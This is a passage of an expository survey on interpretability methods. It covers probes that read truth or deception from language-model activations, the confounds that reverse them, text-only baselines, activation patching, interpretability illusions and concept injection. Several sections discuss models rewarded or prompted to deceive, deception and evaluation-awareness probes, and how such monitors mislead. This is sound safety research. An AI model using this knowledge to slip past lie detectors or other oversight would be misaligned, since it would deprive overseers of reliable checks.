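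Jayabahu trained several models on the game with rewards, and told others in the prompt to deceive rivals. He compared a probe fitted on ally trials with one fitted on both kinds of trial, using the secret bit as the label each time. These are some of the AUROCs for truth on new rival trials, measured at the final layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
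|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other training settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

For Gemma, the second probe recovered the truth perfectly from the same final-layer activations on which the first probe had an AUROC of 0.006. The low AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the truth had disappeared from that layer. Even the first probe's scores contained nearly all the information needed to rank the rival trials, since reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.994.

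The truth matches the prescribed answer on ally trials and is its opposite on rival trials, so no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role gives the truth in all four cases. The second probe therefore can't be reading only the prescribed answer, and the activations must also carry the bit in some other form.

The second probe also had about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the first. Jayabahu did not compare probes fitted on equal numbers of examples, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Still, having too few examples would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, not to 0.006, which is an almost perfect reversal.

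A probe can reverse under aliasing, but it doesn't have to. The last two models in the table gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, so they were wrong about half the time. In these models, probes fitted to ally trials ranked most rival trials correctly. In the models where the probe did reverse, ally-fitted probes at some earlier layers still ranked rival trials perfectly. This may be because the later layers turn the bit into an answer.

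### The same trials with two probes

Researchers who compare prompts or models often fit a new probe for each one. Jayabahu did this for 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive, using Llama-3.1-8B with the same weights. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. When he instead fitted a single probe on a fifteenth wording and used it for the other 14, the AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

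The largest gap between the two probes came from a wording for which both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe had one of 0.986. Both read the same activations, so the difference must come from the probes.

Keeping one probe isn't always better than refitting, however. Jayabahu also used a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on this version at one layer, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

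The inferred version also addresses what Jayabahu considers the main limit of his positive result. In the original game, the secret bit is in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. Even a program that counted the digits in the example prompt could recover the bit. The probe could read Gemma's bit by layer 4 in that game. When Gemma had to infer the bit, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is evidence against direct copying. But none of the tested models reliably deceived rivals in the inferred version, so he could not reproduce the main result.

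Jayabahu presents this as a study of what probes measure. He does not claim that the models believe the secret bit or use the information his probes recover. Researchers have to test that with interventions. He also does not show that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported. His remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

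### Other quantities that agree with truth

A model trained to be honest usually assigns a higher probability to ordinary true statements than to false ones, and it usually follows its instructions by stating the true ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases where truth does not coincide with probability or with following instructions.

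The researchers first had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared the characters' false answers with true answers the same models gave as ordinary assistants. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the character prompt.

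They also built three tests that set truth against one rival each:

- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- *Persona belief*: the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer uses them.

These are the AUROCs for four of the earlier probes and a new one:

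| Data used to fit the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
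| Statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, seven of the eight earlier probes usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. The eighth scored 0.956 but got every case backwards on persona belief.

The new probe's fitting data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer and that answer was also the more probable one, so its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the fitting data included no role-playing characters. But passing the three tests doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe tracks another proxy. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

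A model's judgement of its own answer also usually matches whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether they believed their answers to questions about mathematics and films, then examined the cases where the model rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. The probes read activations from before the question about belief.

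A short calculation shows why a probe can go wrong in these cases. Suppose a correct answer moves the activations by a in one direction and an incorrect one moves them by a in the opposite direction. The model's approval or disapproval moves them by b along a second, perpendicular direction. A simple probe takes the average activations for correct answers that the model endorses and subtracts the average for incorrect answers that it rejects. The two signals always agree in those examples, so the resulting direction combines them. When they conflict,

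score of a wrong but endorsed answer − score of a right but rejected answer = 4(b² − a²)

If approval has the stronger effect on the activations, the probe ranks the wrong answer higher. Lu's probes did this at most layers beyond the early ones. He also built a probe using only the correctness labels, and it followed the model's opinion in all eight comparisons where he fitted it on one subject and tested it on the other. The cases came from questions the model got right only some of the time, and he kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are. Yax and colleagues found a related pattern in models trained to predict their own success. On unfamiliar topics, the models' predictions followed how concentrated the answers were.

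Studies of role-play also depend on whether a probe follows truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared probe scores for false statements the figure would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with scores for false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Role-play consistently raised the scores of the accepted statements relative to the rejected ones, but the accepted statements generally still scored closer to other false statements than to true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true.

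They acknowledge that the probe might follow coherence, likelihood or plausibility instead of belief. A prompt about Darwin also makes Darwin's opinions more probable as text, which could explain the shift. They checked this and found that the direction separating accepted from rejected statements was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that the probe isn't simply detecting what the character would say, but it doesn't rule out a third quantity such as plausibility. Von Klinski and colleagues fitted a similar probe on bare statements. It scored 0.982 on their likelihood test and only 0.621 on persona belief, so likelihood may be the less serious concern.

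A single probe direction may also be too simple to capture how a network represents truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that networks contain several truth directions, some that work across many subjects and others that work in only one. If so, a probe could track truth in one subject and something else in another.

### When the prompt determines the result

A probe can also succeed by detecting features of the question. Researchers have fitted probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly, sometimes using a mix of easy questions about well-known facts and questions about events after the model's training data ended. The model will fail most of the questions about these later events, so a probe that detects recent dates will seem to measure whether the model knows the answer.

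Kazei separated these two possibilities by adding obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar in 1968. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about later events. On an equal mix of well-known questions and questions about later events, guessing that the model gets the well-known ones right and the later ones wrong would be correct 71% of the time. The two kinds are easy to tell apart because nearly all the questions about later events mention a year.

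Kazei then compared the correctness probe with the best of four classifiers that had no access to the activations. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher across all the questions and 3.0 points higher on the older ones, but 2.5 points lower on the obscure ones. These differences were no larger than the variation between test splits. The result was much clearer for Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, another set of factual questions, where its probe did 24.9 points better than the best text-only classifier, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information about correctness that simple features of the question don't provide, although some of it could be the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct.

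The researcher's choice of prompts can also affect a probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these from the difference in average activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, all containing the same task text, which gave 36 possible pairs.

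On four sizes of Qwen2.5, he calculated the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of the model's size. With the same evaluation wording, three different wordings of the ordinary prompts gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. A researcher could therefore report that larger models recognise tests better or worse than smaller ones, depending on how the ordinary prompts were worded. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Averaging over more wordings would make the comparison more reliable, but adding test questions would help little.

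### Controls

A *control task* checks whether a probe could score well even on meaningless labels. Researchers shuffle the labels, refit the probe and compare the two scores. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a test for networks that track parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. The probes' average accuracy was at least 99.97% with the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% with shuffled ones. The activations must therefore contain something that correlates with the real labels.

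Noël used a version of this control on published probes for recognising tests. He built directions by the same method but shuffled the labels. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because each score is the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5, above or below, at any layer. Even a meaningless direction therefore has many chances to score well.

Random labels can't separate aliased quantities, though. Shuffling the truth labels on Jayabahu's ally trials would shuffle the prescribed answers in the same way. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) and similar studies therefore combine random labels with classifiers that see only the text. The 2026 paper gives these classifiers short strings of characters from each scenario, and also compresses the activations to 64 numbers to see how much information survives.

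*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common text-only baseline that turns each prompt into a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary. Each number depends on how often the word occurs in the prompt, with less weight given to words found in most prompts. Researchers then fit the same kind of classifier to these lists as to the activations. A baseline like this had an AUROC of 0.993 on the test set that Noël examined, because the evaluation items were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests.

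Much of a probe's score may come from wording, even when the probe beats its baseline. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) fitted probes to recognise six levels of difficulty in educational questions, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The probes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Word counts alone gave 73%, and sentence embeddings, which summarise a sentence as a list of numbers, gave 62%. Word counts therefore achieved about three-quarters of the probes' improvement over chance.

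The rest might reflect difficulty, or subtler features of the wording that a language model represents but word counts don't capture. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tries to separate these by using another language model as the baseline. Its probe predicted which prompts would derail a model with 70 billion parameters, with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a small model that never gave the derailed responses. The small model must have represented something about the prompts themselves, such as their ambiguity. The larger model may also have represented the prompts in more detail, so its own behaviour may not account for the whole difference.

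*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends using both random labels and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences. A harder test makes those surface differences point to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues did this in *Structured but Silent* (2026) with probes for whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs any processing, and whether it changes something in the world. A probe had to get all three right. In one misleading example, a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests checking live stock, but the answer is already in the request.

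| Test | Probes on four models | Text-only baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary requests | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3–86.0% |
| 220 misleading requests | 58.2–62.3% | 35.9–38.6% |

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points on ordinary requests to 20–24 points on misleading ones. One would expect a wider lead if the probes relied less on surface wording than the baselines did. But the probes' accuracy fell by 30–34 points, so they were still sensitive to wording. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and these requests may not cover every kind of misleading cue.

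### Decoding a condition or a state

A probe can predict its labels correctly even when the labels don't measure the intended state. For example, Touati and Fekete (2026), in *Crouching Task, Hidden State*, recorded people's brain activity, heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements, faces and posture during a stress test that included rest, practice and three levels of mental arithmetic. A classifier identified, with 85% accuracy, which of seven conditions a new participant was in. This accuracy doesn't show that the classifier detects stress, because the labels recorded what the participants were doing, and two people doing the same task may be under very different amounts of stress.

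On recordings with eye tracking, a classifier using only eye movements was 90.3% accurate, compared with 90.8% for one using all the sensors. The tasks had different screen layouts and ways of responding, so where people looked revealed which task they were doing. With or without eye tracking, the classifier's output did not follow errors, missed answers or reaction times within a single condition.

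They also applied the classifier, without further training, to a second task in which people tracked moving discs. It distinguished rest from tracking with an AUROC of 0.960, and easy tracking from hard tracking with an AUROC of 0.639. Across difficulty levels, its output had a correlation of 0.25 with the difficulty participants reported, but among repetitions of the same level the correlation was −0.005. The classifier had therefore learned something that carried over to a new task, but there is little sign that it measured how hard a particular person found the task. Performance is also an imperfect measure of stress, since answers in the arithmetic task became faster but less accurate as the difficulty increased.

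Deception probes have the same difficulty when researchers fit them on prompts that tell a model to be honest or dishonest. The label records the instruction, while the intended target is whether the model lies. If half the trials have each instruction, and each dishonest instruction really calls for a false answer, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree on a fraction of trials equal to

½ [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

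Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the first instruction and 68.8% under the second, so the fraction of trials on which it obeyed is about 0.785. The remaining 21.5% of trials can help separate the two quantities. A model that always obeys has no such trials.

Jayabahu also inserted replies that gave no value for the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still identified which instruction the model had received, with AUROCs of at least 0.989 on familiar wordings and between 0.66 and 0.95 on new ones.

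## Changing internal states to see whether the system uses them

Jayabahu's probes could read a secret bit from a model's activations, but this did not show whether the model used it. To test whether a model uses a state, researchers change the state and observe the output. They can swap in the state from another input, erase the information (for example by setting an activation to its average), or shift the state along some direction, as in steering. Concept-injection experiments also shift the state, but they ask the model to report the planted state.

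An intervention tests a claim only if the researcher predicts how the output should change. If a state tracks whether a cow is present, then replacing the state from a photograph without a cow with the state from a photograph of a cow should change the output from "no cow" to "cow". A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. Without that comparison the result means little, because a large enough change to almost any activation will alter the output. The cow should also be photographed somewhere without grass, such as a beach, because a state that tracked grass instead would produce the same result if the cow were on grass.

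### Swapping states between two runs

A swap between two runs of the same network is called *activation patching*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
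3. Check the answer. If it is now "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

A patch can also replace only part of a component's state. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher measures how far each run's state extends along v, calls these distances p₁ for the saved run and p₂ for the current one, and calculates

new state = old state + (p₁ − p₂) × v

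Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network that returns its input, x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. When x is 3, the hidden state is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. We can then patch units from the x = 5 run into this state, one at a time. Replacing the third unit gives (3, 0, 5) and changes the output to 5. Replacing the first gives (5, 0, 3) and leaves the output at 3. Replacing the second changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. A probe could read x equally well from the first and third units, but the patches show that the output depends on x only through the third.

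Swapping more activations isn't always more informative. If a researcher replaces every activation in a layer with those from another input, the network has to give the other input's answer, whatever the layer represents, because everything later depends on that layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this for inputs of equal length in *Whose Effect Is It?*

Swapping the state at a single word is more informative than swapping a whole layer, because it can fail. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a film review in which an adjective and a verb were either both positive or both negative, and measured how strongly it preferred "terrible" to "great". At layer 2, swapping the state at either word changed this preference about half as much as swapping the whole layer, as one would expect if the sentiment were still stored at those two words. By layer 10, swapping the state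 at the verb had only 9% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The information that the answer depended on had moved towards the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Such a swap shows where the information is but little about its content, because the state at a word carries everything that distinguishes that word from its replacement. The edits to the Othello board and the Manhattan map are stronger evidence because they matched particular content to a particular change in behaviour.

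### Robots that picked up the usual object

Robot policies are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They can contain information that a probe can read but that rarely determines what they do. In much of their training data, each scene always comes with the same task, so a policy can succeed by recognising the scene and ignoring which object the instruction names.

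In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping the scene the same but naming a different object that the robot could see and reach. They then recorded which object the robot clearly approached or tried to handle.

| Setting | Policy | Object now named | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
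| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T identified the object that the instruction now named with almost perfect accuracy. This is less surprising because the probes read the activations at the instruction's words, which included the object's name. Still, the networks retained the name, and the policies responded to language. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on one group of simulated tasks fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

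The study changed the instructions but did not change the activations, so it doesn't show where the name loses its influence. Jiang and colleagues estimated from attention that the instruction's words made up 26–28% of the input to π0.5's action-generating part in one set of simulations, and about 10% on the real robot. They also found that training on robot tasks had reorganised the activations around scenes more than objects. They describe these patterns without claiming to have found the cause.

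In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure and went on to change internal states. They started each simulated scene from the same position several times, naming a different object each time. Ten policies followed all the instructions for only 3.9% of starting positions, compared with 16% expected from choosing at random. An agent based on GPT-6 achieved 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. The policies also had the necessary skills, since nine of the ten could reliably complete at least nine of the ten related training tasks.

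The intervention used Motus, a policy that predicts both a video of what will happen and the robot's movements. It replaced Motus's representation of the future with one from a run that had a different instruction. The predicted movements changed, but a distance-based measure of preference for the other run's target rose by only 0.56 mm on average, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.30 mm. A test that checked only whether the movements changed would have counted this as a success.

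This doesn't rule out that Motus uses its representation of the goal. In a separate test that paired different instructions with the same layout, Motus followed both instructions in only one of 40 pairs. Runs with different instructions may therefore have represented the same goal, in which case swapping states between them would not have changed it. In the swapping experiment, only two of the readable comparisons had different predicted targets. The researchers also calculated the movements without having the robot carry them out.

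### A difficulty reading that did not change reasoning length

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) intervened on a direction in Qwen3.5-4B that they had found with a probe. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they had trained the probe on 497 olympiad mathematics problems to predict, from the prompt alone, the logarithm of the number of tokens the model would write. On problems outside the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the actual lengths.

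The researchers fixed their plan in advance. They shifted the layer 15 activations at every prompt token by two standard deviations along the probe's direction, then had the model solve 60 problems twice under each condition.

| Shift | Change in the probe's reading at later layers | Change in log reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "longer" | +0.187 | −0.003 |
| Towards "shorter" | −0.186 | −0.004 |
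| Random direction, same size | +0.012 | +0.062 |

The later readings moved as expected, and the random shift hardly affected them, so the edit carried through the network. If reasoning length had followed the readings one for one, the "longer" condition would have produced solutions about 30–45% longer than the "shorter" condition. The observed difference was 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 9% shorter to 12% longer. The interval rules out the full effect but not a smaller one. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 96%, so the shifts had not simply damaged the model.

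The model could still use difficulty in some other form. The probe needed 20 to 50 dimensions to read difficulty well, and the experiment shifted only one direction, at one layer and by one amount. Ishraq and colleagues note that a length direction in earlier work by Sheng and colleagues behaved differently from theirs.

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead, because the network may have a backup. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some components of language models do little until another component stops working, and then take over its function. Erasing a state might therefore leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses that state.

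### Paths that the network does not normally use

Successful interventions have a different problem, which Makelov and colleagues call an *interpretability illusion*. Suppose a researcher patches the tiny network that returns x along the direction halfway between its first and second units. Moving from x = 3 to x = 5 adds 1 to both units, so the hidden state becomes (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit.

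This direction combines two units. One varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the other can affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model is given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops before saying who John hands some milk to. It should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model detects whether the repeated name was introduced first or second, then avoids the name in that position. If so, changing its internal state to encode the opposite position should make it answer "John".

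The researchers trained one direction in the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer to have this effect, although the layer seemed to contribute little to the task. They trained another in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They also tested each direction after removing the part they judged to be disconnected from the output. The first column of results shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, so a value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

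| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

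In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence later layers by itself, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Both results fit the illusion. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which is much better evidence that the model uses it.

A third direction provides an even better test because, unlike the first two, it was not trained to change the answer. The researchers used the account of how the model solves the task to predict which change would work, and calculated the direction from the attention of the components that copy the name. It removed 111.5% of the preference and changed 45.1% of the answers.

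Wu and colleagues dispute the distinction between normal and dormant paths in such cases. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network, because describing the same hidden layer with rotated axes makes the illusory direction the one that carries x. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

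### Searches that reward a larger effect

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. In GPT-2, patching along the trained direction had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, which seems odd because the stream contains the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied DAS and found that this is common. Researchers often take a larger effect as a sign that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

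To see why that doesn't follow, suppose the state is a point on a map. Changing the input moves it one unit east, and the output rises by one for every unit it moves east or north. Swapping in the whole state from the changed input raises the output by 1. Patching only along a direction 22.5 degrees north of east raises it by 1.21, because the patch also moves the state north, which changing the input didn't do. Swapping in the rest of the state would move it back south and lower the output by 0.21. If the output depended only on movement north, swapping the whole state would have no effect, but patching along the north-east diagonal would still raise the output by 0.5, which is the illusion described earlier.

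In six small language models, changing the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than changing the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In the film review, for instance, changing the direction at the verb in layer 10 had 86% of the effect of changing the whole input, while changing the whole state there had 9%.

The training goal caused most of the excess. At the last state before the output, directions trained to make the desired answer as probable as possible typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of changing the whole input. When the researchers started from the same directions but trained them to match the effect of changing the whole input, the resulting effects were typically within about 3% of it. A large effect after such a search may therefore reflect the search more than the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing it with the effect of an untrained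 swap of the whole state, which would identify many of these cases.

### States that the network never reaches

An edit can also produce a combination of activations that no ordinary input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common editing methods did this, including adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of input. The change may be harmless, for example if later layers ignore it, but it may also switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive.

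In one example, a network sorts states made of four numbers. The states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network answers "A" if any of them is active. One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and becomes active if the result is above zero. None of the four states activates it.

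The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the silent unit's result is 0.5. The answer changes to "A", as a researcher would have predicted, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising class A. The same edit to the second B state also changes the answer to "A", but through one of the usual units, so the answers alone can't be used to tell which kind of unit caused the change.

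Such an edit may also have effects that the researcher's tests miss. In an extended version of the network, the network still outputs "A" after the edit when a signal from elsewhere is below 0.75, but it outputs a third answer, "C", when the signal is higher. Without the edit, no signal below 1 would produce "C".

This makes it hard to choose how strong an edit should be. The shift of two standard deviations in the reasoning-length study may have been too weak to change behaviour. Grant and colleagues note that other experiments have multiplied a feature's strength by up to 15. A stronger edit is more likely to have an effect, but also more likely to produce an unnatural state. They reduced this problem by training DAS with a penalty for edited states that are far from natural ones. When the penalty was mild, the edits were about as successful as before. They caution that states closer to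 natural ones can still activate hidden paths.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Many interventions test the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher maps the network's states to the algorithm's variables, edits the state that matches one variable, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would if that variable changed. The share of edits that produce the algorithm's answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

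*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network can match almost any algorithm perfectly if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, when every input produces a different internal state, the mapping can work like a lookup table. It assigns each state the values the algorithm requires and translates an edited value back into some state that gives the right answer.

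Their experiments support this. On the task about Mary and John, they reached 100% accuracy with language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the solution.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but they then assume that the network stores its information linearly. Allowing other mappings makes success too easy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A mapping's simplicity does seem to matter, since the mappings needed for a perfect match became simpler during training.

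Restricting the mappings to linear ones may miss little in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing in nonlinear form a variable that affects its behaviour, although small recurrent networks do so. This is only weak evidence, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

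Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these disputes arise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation and illustrate them with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from a layer | Refusal is decodable there |
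| Intervention | Editing the layer changes how often the model refuses | The edit affects refusals under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model answered, a particular edit would have made it refuse | The edit would have worked in that case |

None of these shows that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might have the same effect. A successful edit also doesn't show that the model needs that layer to refuse. *Before the Choice* makes similar distinctions for planning, where it calls for separate evidence of information about a possible future, the process that constructs it, and its influence on a choice.

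Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. They call this a pilot study, and their count depended on how they interpreted words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

They also say that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single edit to a single prompt, because a researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same input, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims that a state was necessary are harder to verify, because the answer depends on whether backup components are allowed to respond when the researcher removes the state.

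Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that a test could refute, that others can reproduce and that predict new behaviour. They object that editing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as editing a different feature. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A unit that makes the model choose masculine words could represent either property. Editing the unit would change the gender of the translation whichever property it represents, so the researcher would have to test it on sentences in which only one property is present.

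Neel Nanda, who also worked on the illusion study, and colleagues proposed a more pragmatic standard in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge a method by the behaviour it produces on those tasks. On this view, someone who wants shorter answers from a model needs an edit that shortens them, whether or not it reveals what normally makes the model stop. Lee and colleagues describe a practical success of this kind, in which Koh and colleagues built a network that assessed knee osteoarthritis from X-rays using concepts that medical experts had specified. Correcting the network's predictions of those concepts improved its results.

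Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that whether it does depends on what the method has found inside the model. They cite probes that failed when the data changed. These probes were built on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features.

The pragmatic standard seems sufficient when researchers can test a method on a fair sample of the cases they care about. But it can't show whether a state tracks its target, because a method's success is also a performance score and may depend on a proxy. This matters most for problems such as detecting deception, where the test may leave out the most important cases. Theoretical guarantees don't remove this difficulty, because they hold only if the data meet certain assumptions, and researchers have to check those assumptions on the cases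 they have.

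## Planting a known state and asking the model to report it

Researchers who edit a network's activations know what they changed, so they can check whether a language model's statements about its own internal states are true. Without such an edit, these statements are hard to check, because models learn from many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings and can produce a plausible one whatever their activations are. A model can also sometimes infer the answer from the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a study in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input did just as well, so the task didn't require access to any internal state.

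Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by planting the state himself. His method, *concept injection*, is a form of steering:

1. Record the model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on half of the trials.
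3. Add a multiple of the vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the answer.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The prompt was the same with or without the injection. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The report also had to come before the concept's name, because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer from its own words that something was wrong.

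Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best of the nine Claude models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Weak injections often went unreported, and strong ones produced garbled text. In one trial with a vector for the ocean, the model denied having an injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

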